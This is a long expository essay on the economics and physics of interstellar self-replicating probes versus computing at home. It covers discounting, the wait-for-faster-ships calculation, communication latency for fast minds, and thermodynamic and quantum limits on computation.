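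The result also depends on how fast the machines copy themselves. At Barnard's star, Freitas's slow-growing factory would take over a thousand years to produce as much as home had spent. By that measure, home would win even with a growth rate below a tenth of a per cent. If the machines double every two years, which is closer to Ellery's estimate, a colony would need about 130 years to grow from three tonnes to half the mass of Mercury, the mass Armstrong and Sandberg use for their collectors. *D* would then be about 180 years, and home would win if its resources doubled at least every 3.6 years.

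Armstrong and Sandberg's own estimate is faster. They calculate that machines on Mercury, starting with one square kilometre of solar panels, could take the planet apart in 31 years, because each new collector supplies energy for mining more material. They assume it takes five years to process each batch of material and put it into orbit. If building takes 31 years instead of ten, *D* is 79 years and the rate needed at home falls from 0.6 to 0.44.

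Machines also break down. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) describes a set of simple machines that together could copy themselves, and acknowledges that if one of them fails, the whole mechanism stops. Extra machines working in parallel would help only a little, because the parts depend closely on each other. A single wrong bit in the instructions should do little harm, but a missing or additional bit could have profound effects. The paper gives no estimate for wear, because wear depends on how engineers build the machines. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) argues more broadly that probes may face the same limits on survival as living organisms, and that spreading through space could be almost as hard for them.

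A colony can tolerate many failures as long as it makes copies faster than it loses them. If a tenth of its machines fail in each copying cycle, their number grows by 80 per cent per cycle instead of 100, and building takes about 18 per cent longer. If half fail, the colony stops growing.

Copying errors threaten a single colony less than a wave of probes crossing the galaxy. In a colony that doubles 65 times, a typical machine is only a few dozen copies removed from the original, compared with 5,000 generations in Anderson's crossing of the galaxy. Wiley points out that a human lifetime involves about 100,000 times as many cell divisions as a galaxy-wide mission would need probe copies, and many people never develop cancer. But he counts only about one copy per star, whereas a colony that grows by replication makes an enormous number around a single star.

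A heavier replicator, a lost probe or an expensive launcher reduces *R*, but the growth rate home needs depends on *R* only through its logarithm. With a 500-tonne replicator and fusion brakes, the launch mass would rise from ten tonnes to about 1,640, but the required rate would fall only from 0.6 to 0.51 a year. If only one probe in a million succeeded, the rate would be 0.36. Slow building has a larger effect because the rate is inversely proportional to *D*. The argument for staying at home is therefore much stronger if colonies take centuries to build than if probes are heavy or unreliable.

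### The launch as a financial investment

Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future of civilisation, made a similar comparison in 2018, using interest rates. He estimated that a colony which surrounded its star with solar collectors could eventually harvest at least 10²⁵ times the energy used on the trip. The ten-tonne probe gives nearly the same figure, because a Sun-like star emits about 10¹⁵ times the launch energy each year for about ten billion years.

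This figure does not belong in the formula for *g*, because nearly all of the energy arrives billions of years after the launch. At any ordinary discount rate, only the first few decades of the colony's output matter. Shulman's multiplier describes the return for investors who do not discount, and he considers that return overwhelming.

He then asked what would happen at ordinary interest rates. His table gives the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps after a delay. These are some of the entries:

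| Yearly discount | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 3% | 0.22 | 0.048 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 7% | 0.027 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻³² |
| 10% | 0.0052 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |

The launch is worthwhile if an entry multiplied by *R* exceeds 1. With an *R* of 10¹⁵, a return after 50 years is still worth trillions of times the energy invested, even at 10 per cent. A return after 500 years is worth more than the energy invested at 3 per cent, but less at 7. Shulman concluded that a probe travelling at a tenth of light speed could comfortably recover its energy at current rates, while one travelling at a hundredth would need a low rate or fast construction.

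He did not assume that current interest rates would last. A robotic economy with plenty of unused matter might double every few months, which would push rates very high. They would fall again as the economy approached the limits of the solar system, and then depend on how patient investors were and how safe they felt. An investor who expects to lose 2 per cent a year to a wealth tax must discount by at least that much, and the risk of losing property to war or revolution has a similar effect.

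Uncertainty about future rates favours the probe. Shulman cites the climate economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that an investor unsure of the right rate should use a lower one for the distant future. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 7 per cent a year. After 500 years, a benefit keeps 61 per cent of its value at the lower rate and almost none at the higher. The average is about 30 per cent, which corresponds to a rate of only 0.24 per cent a year.

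The colony would sell information, such as research results, designs and entertainment. Shulman thinks this would work for anything that many computers can develop in parallel. He also considers shipping physical goods, and suggests that a fast transport might deliver between 0.1 and 50 per cent of the energy used to send it. Even at 0.1 per cent, the return would be enormous if the colony could use a star's entire output.

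The calculation holds only if the sender can claim the returns. If the colonists keep what they produce and only trade with home, everyone at home benefits from the trade, but whoever paid for the launch gets no extra reward. The colony is then a public good, and each possible sender has a reason to let somebody else pay. Shulman thinks a large government might still find a launch worthwhile, and that rich individuals might pay to go as colonists.

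He suggests that extraordinarily stable artificial intelligence might enforce the sender's claim over such distances. The sender would have to receive some of the output for the probe to beat computing at home, but a tiny share could be enough. If the sender received only a billionth, an *R* of 10¹⁵ would shrink to a million, and home would still have to double its resources every 2.9 years to do better.

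### Waiting for a faster ship

An agent that accepts this argument may still do better to wait for a faster probe. Kennedy (2006) called this the incentive trap in *Interstellar Travel* and used a "wait calculation" to find when voyagers should leave.

If today's ship needs τ₀ years for a journey and speeds double every *h* years, a ship that leaves after *t* years arrives after a total of

*T* = *t* + τ₀ · 2^(−*t*/*h*)

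At first, each year of waiting shortens the journey by more than a year. Later, it shortens the journey by less than a year, so further waiting delays arrival. The probe arrives earliest if it leaves when the journey time has fallen to *h*/ln 2, or about 1.44 times the doubling time *h*.

Kennedy's example is a journey to Barnard's star, six light-years away, which would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second. Centauri Dreams quotes his calculation that if speeds double every century, the journey takes 100 years after a wait of 690, for a total of 790. Leaving slightly earlier gives the earliest arrival. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) gives Kennedy's figures as a wait of about 635 years and a journey of 145, for a total of 780.

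The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, compared a steam locomotive of 1804 with Voyager 1 and found that top speeds had doubled about every 15 years. At that rate, waiting is not worthwhile once a journey takes less than about 22 years. Because speed cannot keep doubling near the speed of light, he also corrected the formula by letting the probe's energy grow instead. For Alpha Centauri, he found that waiting stops being useful once a probe can reach 19.6 per cent of light speed. Heller does not claim that the trend will continue, and it is based on two very different technologies.

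For the ten-tonne probe, whose journey takes 43.7 years, Heller's rate would justify a wait of about 15 years. A probe that left then would take about 22 years and arrive seven years before one that left today. With Kennedy's doubling time of a century, there would be no reason to wait, because the journey is already much shorter than 144 years. The calculation doesn't support staying at home for good in either case.

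Waiting also has risks. Kennedy argued that if growth slows, leaving earlier may turn out to be better, and that voyagers should not count on a sudden breakthrough. A reader of Centauri Dreams noted that a calculation that took him a year on a $100,000 computer in 1982 would later have taken less than two hours on a $400 one. But he argued that manufacturers would never have developed the cheaper computer if everybody had waited for it. Ships may likewise improve only if somebody builds the slower ones first.

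Leaving at the wrong time is worse when there are rivals. Kennedy (2013) argued that only the first to arrive can be sure of a return on their investment, and Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, also stresses the advantage of reaching resources first. Kennedy adds that voyagers' technology stops improving once they leave. This matters less for a probe that can receive new designs by radio, although a radio message cannot increase its speed.

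### The conditions for home to win

Failures and lost claims can be added to the formula for growth. Let *p* be the chance that the colony succeeds and *s* the share of its output that the sender receives. Let *g* be either the rate at which the probe's resources would keep multiplying at home until the first signal, or the agent's discount rate, whichever is higher. If computing is equally useful wherever it happens, home wins exactly when

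*g* > ln(*psR*)/*D*

For Alpha Centauri, with an *R* of 10¹⁵, a one-in-ten chance of success and a 1 per cent share of the output, the threshold is 0.48 a year. For staying home to be the better choice, home's resources would have to double at least every 17 months or so until the first signal arrived, or the agent would have to discount the future by at least 0.48 a year.

An agent that neither discounts nor expects growth should keep the probe at home in only two cases. The first is when *psR* is 1 or less, because the expected return then never exceeds what the agent gives up by sending the probe. The second is when the agent has no use for results that arrive after the break-even time, for example because by then it will have finished every calculation it cares about at home.

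## Fast thinking and the wait for an answer

The ten-tonne probe to Alpha Centauri has a return delay of 58 calendar years. A mind running on electronics could think much faster than a human, so those 58 years would seem much longer to it. Cannell devoted much of his essay to this difference, although he later said his case for staying at home did not depend on it.

### How long a delay feels

A mind's speed-up factor is how many times faster than a human it thinks. Cannell estimated it from hardware speed. A neuron can fire at most about a thousand times a second, so he counted a second of human thought as roughly 1,000 cycles. A chip running at a billion cycles a second would finish those 1,000 cycles in a millionth of a second, for a speed-up factor of a million. If engineers reduced the number of cycles to 100 and raised the speed to 100 billion a second, the factor would be a billion.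 Cannell acknowledged that this would take major advances in how engineers build and connect circuits.

A wait feels longer by the same factor, and light seems slower.

| | Human speed | A million times faster | A billion times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second feels like | 1 second | 12 days | 32 years |
| Light seems to travel at | 300,000 km a second | 300 metres a second | 30 centimetres a second |
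| A quarter-second internet delay feels like | a quarter of a second | 3 days | 8 years |
| A signal from Alpha Centauri seems to take | 4.4 years | 4.4 million years | 4.4 billion years |
| The 58-year return delay feels like | 58 years | 58 million years | 58 billion years |

To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, light seems about as fast as an airliner. At a billion times human speed, the probe's first report would seem to take four times the present age of the universe to arrive. (Cannell's figure for the apparent speed of light at that rate, 300 centimetres a second, is ten times too high.)

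### How large a single mind can be

In a 2018 newspaper column, quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018), the physicist Frank Wilczek considered a computer that runs at 10 gigahertz, or ten billion steps a second. Light travels just over an inch between steps. If the parts of a mind need up-to-date information from each other at every step, they cannot be much further apart than that. Wilczek concluded that advanced thinkers who wanted to be both "quick-witted and coherent" would keep their technology small.

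Cannell's limit is looser. He thought the core of a mind sped up a billion times would have to fit inside a desktop computer's case, which light crosses in about one subjective second. The mind could store more of its knowledge further away, but would have to wait longer to reach it.

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a study of planet-sized and larger computers, measured the problem with a ratio:

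*S* = length / (signal speed × time per step)

*S* is roughly the number of steps that one part of a system completes while it waits for a signal from the other side. The human brain is 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at 100 metres a second and each step takes a thousandth of a second, so its *S* is about 1. A human-like mind whose signals travelled at light speed could be up to 30,000 kilometres across before delays forced it to think more slowly than we do. This limit shrinks in proportion to the speed of thought, to 30 metres at a million times human speed and 3 centimetres at a billion times.

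His later aleph.se post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, gives the size limit for a sphere whose parts must all stay in step. If each step takes a time *t*, the radius must be less than *ct*/2, or *ct*/4 if the parts need replies as well as messages. A computer the size of the Earth could keep all its parts in step only about 25 times a second.

But the parts of a larger mind do not all need to be synchronised. In the brain, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower high-level systems intervene when necessary. Sandberg suggests that a very large computer could have many more such levels, with the highest ones running very slowly. The aleph.se post uses this idea to answer the claim that fast civilisations would ignore the outside world because it hardly seems to move. Even if the universe seems frozen to individual members, it might move at a convenient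 speed for the civilisation as a whole.

A mind spread between here and Alpha Centauri would take about 44 years to think what a human thinks in a second, at the same brain-like ratio that gave the limit of 30,000 kilometres. The two sites could still cooperate, but for nearly all purposes they would be separate minds.

Long waits are also unavoidable at home. Sandberg sketches a computer called Uranos, a Dyson shell as wide as the Earth's orbit, in which signals between distant parts take 660 seconds on average. To a mind sped up by a factor of a million, that feels like 21 years. A signal from Alpha Centauri takes about 200,000 times as long, but such a mind would have to tolerate waits of 21 years to make much use of even its own planetary system.

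### How distant groups drift apart

Cannell also compared message delays with the time a step of thought takes, which he estimated at about a millisecond for humans. In early human history, a message to a distant group took months, or more than a billion steps. Groups invented new words and ideas faster than they could exchange them, so languages and cultures split. A message around the world now takes a few hundred steps, and Cannell thinks cultures have begun to converge again.

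For faster minds, communication would again seem slow. If minds ran a million times faster, a message across the Earth would take about 100 million steps, as it did before the telegraph. At a billion times faster, the delay would resemble that of prehistory, and Cannell doubted that a single government could hold such a world together.

By the same measure, a signal from Alpha Centauri takes about 140 billion steps at ordinary human speed. Even a colony of human-speed minds would therefore drift away from home, and faster thinking would increase the drift.

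This could reduce the information return, because colonists whose language and interests had changed might send home little that was useful there, or nothing at all. It could also make what they did send more valuable. Two groups that had developed separately for millions of subjective years would be less likely to duplicate each other's work, so people at home could not assume they would have produced the same results. Not every colony needs minds that can drift. A program that tests one number after another could do the same job for centuries, as long as it corrected its errors.

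One of Cannell's readers pointed out that distance already matters in electronic markets, where trading machines make decisions so quickly that the market changes before news can travel more than a few kilometres. The reader added that computers increasingly need fewer resources to repeat a calculation than to transmit its result. This resembles the information-return argument on a small scale, and the argument works whenever computers at home can repeat the calculation before the answer could arrive.

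### Latency and throughput

Wilczek's conclusion depends on the premise that "effective computation must involve interactions", which Rough Type's *AI*, a post on a technology blog, quotes from his column. A conversation certainly involves interactions, but a computer can do many calculations with almost no communication between its parts. For those calculations, the distance between the parts matters little.

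Such calculations need high throughput but can tolerate long latency. Another reader thought Cannell had confused latency with bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second. Cannell replied that he had discussed both, and that faster thinking makes both worse. A link that carries a gigabyte per second provides only a kilobyte per subjective second to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human.

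He is right about the link, but home and the colony can increase bandwidth by building more transmitters. They cannot reduce latency below the time light takes to travel between them. Sandberg quotes David Clark's remark, "You can't bribe God," on why extra money can solve bandwidth problems but not latency problems.

Running a mind faster reduces the time each step of its reasoning takes, but it does not increase the total amount of thinking unless the hardware also does more work. Suppose the computers at home can run a million minds at human speed. They could instead run one mind a million times faster, but the total amount of thinking would be the same. An agent with a fixed amount of hardware must therefore choose between many slow minds and a few fast ones, which may finish a long chain of reasoning sooner.

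Running faster may even produce less computing. The aleph.se post considers a type of circuit that uses a thousandth of the power when it runs at 3 per cent of its full speed, so each joule does about 30 times as much work. A home with plenty of matter but limited energy could do more computing by building more of these circuits and running them slowly. The wait for the probe would also feel shorter to its minds.

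### A search that another star can share

A colony is most useful for a task that divides into independent parts and has a short answer that is easy to check. Suppose home is searching for the 192-bit key to an encrypted message. There are about 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ possible keys, and testing each one takes 1,000 operations. At the 10⁵¹ operations a second that Sandberg estimates for Uranos, home would need 199 years to try them all.

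A colony at Alpha Centauri with the same computing power could share the search, with home working upwards from the lowest number and the colony working downwards from the highest. The colony's results would start to arrive in year 58, and the two would cover all the keys by about year 128. Since the right key could be anywhere, home would find it after an average of 99 years alone, or 75 with the colony's help.

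The two sites do not have to exchange anything during the search. The probe can carry the test, the answer is only 24 bytes, and home can check it with 1,000 operations. A report that the colony has found nothing is harder to check. Home would have to trust the colony or repeat its work, though it could hide a few known answers in the colony's range to see whether the colony reports them.

However, each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a second star lets home find a key at most one bit longer in the same time. Even 250 billion stars would add only 38 bits. Better algorithms can make a bigger difference. Sandberg notes that a quantum computer can search a database in about the square root of the usual number of steps. With a similar reduction in the key search, home would finish long before the probe arrived.

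Faster hardware has a similar effect. If computers became a million times more productive, those at home could finish the original search in less than two hours. The key would have to be about 20 bits longer for the search to take them more than 58 years. There is always a larger search that the colony could share, but it matters only if the agent wants the answer.

### Reasoning that has to stay in one place

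A task of the same size gains nothing from the colony if each step depends on the one before. Suppose a computer squares a number, divides by another number, squares the remainder, and repeats this with no known shortcut. If each round takes a trillionth of a second, the computer completes about 6 × 10²¹ rounds in 199 years. The colony cannot start in the middle because each round needs the remainder from the round before. The computer at home takes 199 years with or without the colony, and if the whole task is sent to the colony, the answer arrives after 257 years.

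Most large tasks mix the two kinds of work. By Amdahl's law, the part of a task that cannot be sped up limits how much faster the whole task can become. Suppose that a tenth of the 199 years of work is a single chain of steps that can begin only after the rest is finished. Even with unlimited colonies at the distance of Alpha Centauri, their results would not start to reach home until year 58. The chain would then take another 20 years, so home could not finish before about year 78.

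The same law limits what fast thinking can achieve. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* applies it to a fictional room in which time runs faster than outside, and finds surprisingly few uses for the room. It argues that an emulated brain would avoid most of the room's disadvantages and could make good use of extra speed. But neither the room nor an emulated brain can speed up the rest of the world. A research project might need a century of human thought and one 8.7-year exchange of messages with Alpha Centauri. Speeding up the thinking by a factor of a million would cut it to less than an hour, but the whole project would be only about 12 times faster.

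Decisions that need constant exchange are the least suitable for a distant colony. If two teams revise a plan in turn and need 20 rounds to agree, signal travel alone would take about 175 years between the Solar System and Alpha Centauri. It would take about 11 hours between opposite sides of a Dyson shell as wide as the Earth's orbit.

The amount of work between messages therefore matters more than the size of the task. A colony that works for a century before it needs a reply spends about 8 per cent of its time waiting. If it needs a reply after every day of work, that share rises to more than 99.9 per cent. It could restore its throughput by working on other tasks while it waits, but each task would still take just as long.

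### Whether a fast mind would refuse to wait

Many of Cannell's readers took him to mean that fast minds would be too impatient to explore, and several objected that he was attributing human feelings to them. An artificial mind whose goals require it to wait for a message can wait. One reader said that if he got bored of watching a bullet cross a room, he would go to sleep for a few milliseconds. Others noted that an uploaded human would not always have to run at top speed.

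If all of home pauses or slows down during the wait, it gets less computing done. If computers that could run a million times faster than a brain ran at human speed for 58 years, they would do only as much work as they could in half an hour at full speed. But only the minds that find the wait unpleasant have to slow down. A reader of Centauri Dreams argued that slower minds would never displace their faster and more capable peers. This may be true where the first to react wins, but where energy is scarce, slow minds may get more done with the same energy.

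Another objection was that a mind that thinks a million times faster might also live a million times longer in subjective terms. If its hardware lasts 10,000 calendar years, the return delay is about half a per cent of its life, however fast it thinks. If it lives for 80 subjective years, its life takes 42 minutes, and about 725,000 such lifetimes pass before the report arrives. How many calendar years the mind lasts therefore matters more than how fast it thinks.

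Cannell replied that his case was "not based on issues of patience" but on economics. He said he should perhaps remove the sentence about how long interstellar travel would feel, because it wasn't really relevant. He thought an agent that wants to grow can multiply much faster by improving its computers than by sending out ships, which would take centuries to double its population.

One reader objected that the discount rate should depend on how long an agent expects to survive and how far ahead it can usefully plan, not on how fast it thinks. Cannell tended to agree, but thought it would be hard to show that this must always be true. He added that fast thinking makes the returns on better computers seem just as slow as the returns on space travel.

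If the discount rate did follow thinking speed, a mind with a speed-up factor of a million that discounted by 3 per cent per subjective year would halve the value of a benefit for every 12 minutes of delay. Even with an *R* of 10¹⁵, it would reject any return that took more than about ten hours. This would rule out a chip factory that takes a year to build as well as a probe to Alpha Centauri. Cannell noted that at a factor of a billion, a new generation of hardware would take about a million subjective years even if engineers could introduce it in eight hours. An agent this impatient would not make the investments in computing that he recommends.

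The rest of Cannell's case compares growth at home with the delay. He said that space travel makes sense only if growth like Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, stops completely. But he also expected minds a million times faster than ours to end Moore's law soon in calendar time. If they did so within a few years, computing at home would stop growing at that rate long before the 58 years the probe needs were over.

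### Slowing down the whole civilisation

A civilisation could also make the wait feel shorter by living where time passes more slowly. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) proposes this for humans with ordinary lifespans. Relativity allows fast travellers to cross the galaxy within their own lifetimes, but tens of thousands of years pass at home, so everyone they knew there is dead when they return. If the whole civilisation lives in fast-moving vessels, travellers and their friends can age by similar amounts.

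One possible location is close to Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. The vessels would orbit just outside the distance at which light itself can circle the black hole. For a black hole that does not spin, the time dilation factor, the number of outside years that pass for each year on board, is

Γ = √[*r*/(*r* − 3*M*)]

where *r* is the radius of the orbit and *M* is the black hole's mass expressed as a length. Reiss and Feng calculate that people could tolerate a factor of about 100 there before the difference in gravity between head and feet became uncomfortable. By their formula, the orbit would be only about 1,900 kilometres outside the light's path, which has a radius of 19 million kilometres. Such orbits are unstable, so the vessels would have to keep correcting their course. The real black hole probably also spins rapidly, which would change the calculation.

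A delay of 58 years would feel like seven months on board. But computers on board would also do only seven months of work in that time, so the civilisation would lose 99 per cent of the computing it could have done elsewhere with the same machines.

Reiss and Feng also describe a network of vessels that accelerate and brake between meeting points thousands of light-years apart, reaching a factor of 10,000. At that factor, their computers would do about two days of work in 58 years. Minds that ran their programs more slowly would find the wait just as short without having to move, and they could use the spare computing for something else.

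The vessels also need power to stay in orbit, because they have to push through gas falling towards the black hole. For one vessel with a cross-section of 1,000 square metres, Reiss and Feng estimate between 4.5 × 10¹³ and 4.5 × 10¹⁹ watts, and they think the higher figure is more realistic. At the higher figure, a single vessel would use as much energy every tenth of a second as the kinetic energy of the ten-tonne probe at a tenth of light speed.

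The civilisation could avoid most of the loss of computing by leaving its computers outside, where they would do 100 years of work for every year on board. Reiss and Feng imagine automatic stations elsewhere that would beam power to the vessels. But the civilisation would have little time to react if something went wrong outside, and Reiss and Feng warn that hostile civilisations could arise in what would seem a short time on board. If time on board passed 10,000 times more slowly than outside, a rival could go from the first farms to spaceflight in little more than a year of on-board time.

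## Physical limits on computing at home

Home can stay ahead of a colony at Alpha Centauri only if its computing doubles about every 14 months until the first signal arrives, 58 years after launch. That is about 50 doublings. Whether that many are possible depends on how much computing the laws of physics allow per kilogram and per joule.

### The heat from erasing a bit

A computer erases a bit when it resets it to 0, whether the bit held a 0 or a 1 before. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this always releases some heat. The smallest possible amount is

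*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why. The laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state, so the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it goes into another bit, the computer has only moved it. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it leaves as heat.

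At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun's whole output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts could therefore power at most 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second.

Cannell estimated in 2015 that reliably erasing a bit in a real machine takes about one electronvolt, nearly 60 times the theoretical minimum. This would reduce the Sun's total to 2.4 × 10⁴⁵ erasures per second. He added that computers already use most of their energy to move bits.

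### The energy a computer contains

Landauer's formula gives the energy that a computer loses as heat. Another limit depends on the energy it contains while it runs, which it can keep and use again. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a quantum system with average energy *E*, measured from the lowest energy it can have, needs at least

*t* = *h*/4*E*

to change into a completely distinguishable state. Here *h* is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A system can flip back and forth between two states at this speed, but a long series of different states takes at least twice as long per step. Adding one joule to a computer can therefore add at most about 3 × 10³³ operations a second, however many processors share it.

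*Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) still treats the limit as fundamental, and adds that a system can reach it only in very restricted kinds of state.

Lloyd applied the formula to an imaginary one-kilogram computer that turns all its mass into energy. It would contain 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by *E* = *mc*², so it could do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ simple operations a second. Its memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million kelvins, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Ten tonnes of such computers would be about 5,000 times as fast as Uranos, the computer around the Sun that Sandberg sketched.

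But such a machine would make errors, and it would have to get rid of them as heat. Lloyd calculated that it would overheat if it made more than about one error in ten billion operations. Even at that error rate, 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through one kilogram of it, which is slightly more than the Sun's whole output. The ten tonnes would need the output of more than 10,000 Suns.

Lloyd also considered a computer of ordinary matter in which each atomic nucleus holds one bit. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ nuclei, and each could change about 10¹⁵ times a second, which gives 10⁴⁰ operations a second. If every operation erased a bit at 300 kelvins, the kilogram would produce 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat. To radiate that heat at the same temperature, it would need 120 times the Earth's surface area.

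The Sun could power only about 13,000 tonnes of these computers, a tiny fraction of the matter in the planets. For a computer that erases bits at this rate, energy runs out long before matter does, and another star would provide more energy.

### How many doublings are left

Humanity uses roughly 20 terawatts. The Sun emits about 1.9 × 10¹³ times as much, so our energy use could double 44 times before reaching the Sun's total output. At the 1.9 per cent annual growth that Millis found for world energy production, this would take about 1,600 years. If energy use doubled every 14 months, as it would have to for home to keep up with the colony, it would take 51 years. Growth would then stop seven years before the first signal arrived, six doublings short of the 50 that home needs.

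Home could get more power by mining hydrogen from the Sun and fusing it faster than the Sun does. Reaching 50 doublings would take about 50 times the Sun's output, and at that rate a ten-billion-year supply of fuel would run out in about 200 million years. But the colony could do the same with its own star, and *R* would rise by the same factor.

A similar comparison applies whichever resource runs out first. Let *S* be the total resources of a planetary system, *H* the resources that home uses at launch and *P* the resources that go into the probe. Home can increase its resource use by a factor of at most *S*/*H*. A colony that takes over a similar system has an *R* of *S*/*P*. A home that can launch a probe uses more resources than go into the probe, so *S*/*P* is always larger than *S*/*H*.

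Growth alone cannot keep home ahead of a colony that fills a similar system before it sends back results. A civilisation that already uses all its star's light is in the weakest position, because it has no room left to grow. A high discount rate could still make staying home the better choice, because its effect does not depend on how much room home has.

### Better designs reach the colony too

Computing grows both because it uses more energy and because engineers get more operations out of each joule and kilogram. Lloyd took Moore's law to mean a doubling every two years and called it "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". At that rate, it would take about 200 years to go from the 10¹⁰ operations a second of the computers he knew to the 10⁴⁰ of his ordinary-matter computer. Design could therefore keep improving for longer than the probe takes to report.

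Although home can radio its designs to the colony, the results that reach home at any moment come from designs that left 8.7 years before. If designs double the output of a computer every *h* years, the colony's results lag behind home's by a factor of

2^(8.7/*h*)

With a doubling every two years, the factor is about 20, which reduces an *R* of 10¹⁵ to about 5 × 10¹³ and the growth rate required at home from 0.6 to 0.54 a year. Both the colony and home have to rebuild their computers to use a new design.

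For the lag alone to cancel an *R* of 10¹⁵, designs would have to double in output every 64 days. At that rate they would go from 10¹⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations in about 17 years and then stop improving. The colony would receive the final design four years later, long before its first report reached home. Better designs therefore favour home only while they keep improving very quickly, and faster improvement reaches the physical limits sooner.

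### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An AND operation loses information because an output of 0 could come from any of three pairs of inputs, while a NOT operation loses none because its output shows what the input was. In 1973, the physicist Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation with operations that lose no information. The computer keeps its intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs backwards to return its working memory to the starting state. In principle, only preparing fresh memory, recording the answer and correcting errors would then require energy.

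Reversible computing would allow much more computing at home. Suppose that all the matter of the planets, about 2.7 × 10²⁷ kilograms, worked as Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer. It would do 2.7 × 10⁶⁷ operations a second, and the Sun's output would be enough to correct one error in every 2 × 10²⁰ operations at 300 kelvins. If the machines made fewer errors than that, matter would run out before energy. Without reversible computing, the Sun could power only 13,000 tonnes of these computers, and growing from that mass to the mass of the planets would take 67 doublings.

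But the colony could use the same method, and would have its own planets to build from. Matter would also matter more than before, because even reversible machines lose some energy when they run at a finite speed. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, notes that this cost per operation falls roughly in proportion to the time each operation takes. If *N* machines share a power supply *p*, the total number of operations a second is then proportional to

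√(*pN*)

With reversible computing, four times as many machines running at half the speed do twice as much work with the same power. Taking over a second system with as much matter and power also doubles the total work. Reversible computing therefore reduces the need for energy, but a civilisation still has a reason to want more matter and energy.

### Cold computers

The cost of erasing a bit also falls in proportion to the temperature.

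| Temperature of the surroundings | Where or when | Erasures per joule, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K | Room temperature | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 3.5 K | Between the stars near the Sun | 3 × 10²² |
| 2.7 K | Far from any galaxy today | 3.9 × 10²² |
| 10⁻⁸ K | Space in about 270 billion years | 10³¹ |
| 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | Space in about 1.4 trillion years | 3.9 × 10⁵² |

A refrigerator cannot provide these gains, because keeping a computer colder than its surroundings takes work, and even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy that the colder erasures saved. To achieve them, the computer has to send its heat somewhere that is already cold.

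A colder computer also needs a much larger radiator, because the heat that a surface radiates falls with the fourth power of its temperature. A sphere radiating the Sun's whole output at 300 kelvins would need a radius 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 30 kelvins, each joule would erase ten times as many bits, but the radius would be 100 times as large, nearly six times Neptune's distance from the Sun. All the matter in the planets, spread over this larger sphere, would come to about 300 grams per square metre, most of it hydrogen and helium.

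The need for radiators favours spreading out. If the power supply at home doubled but the radiator stayed the same, the radiator would get hotter and each erasure would take more energy, so the computers at home could do only 68 per cent more erasures. A colony with its own star and its own radiator would double the total.

Cannell combined these ideas in 2015. He expected advanced civilisations to build cold, reversible quantum computers, each between an asteroid and a planet in size, with thick shielding against stray particles. He thought civilisations would place these computers as far as possible from hot stars and could run them on fusion reactors for millions or billions of years. He expected that energy would no longer be a serious constraint, and he gave less than a 10 per cent chance that civilisations would keep harvesting starlight on a large scale.

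This removes much of the reason to want another star's light, but not the reason to want another system's matter. Cannell thought the best strategy for the first civilisations in a galaxy would probably still include sending probes and construction machines to nearby systems, while the cold computers moved into empty space. He also thought a civilisation would want to hide these computers, since a fast projectile could easily destroy one.

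Cold computing may also make nearer destinations useful. Cannell cited an estimate that the galaxy could contain up to 100,000 free-floating bodies for every star, most of them much smaller than the Earth but some larger than Jupiter. If there are that many and they are evenly spread, the nearest would be about a tenth of a light-year away, and the ten-tonne probe would get there in about a year. With ten years for building, the return delay would be about 11 years instead of 58, so computing at home would have much less time to get ahead. The figure of 100,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be far smaller.

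### Black holes as computers

Smart expects computing to become denser until intelligence occupies something like a black hole, which he regards as an ideal computer. Lloyd's calculations support only part of this. A one-kilogram black hole could do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, the same number as his one-litre computer of the same mass, because compressing matter does not give it more energy. Compression would also reduce the computer's memory from 2 × 10³¹ bits to 4 × 10¹⁶.

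A black-hole computer would spend less time waiting for signals between steps. In the one-litre computer, a bit can flip about ten billion times while a signal crosses the machine. In a black hole, a flip takes about as long as the crossing, so every bit can take part in every step. This would suit the long chains of reasoning that a distant colony cannot speed up.

However, a small black hole loses its mass as radiation and disappears. Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram hole would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, long enough for at most about 10³² operations. *Black Hole Computers*, his Scientific American article with the physicist Jack Ng, puts the lifetime at only 10⁻²¹ seconds. A kilogram of Lloyd's ordinary-matter computer would do 10³² operations in ten nanoseconds and could then continue.

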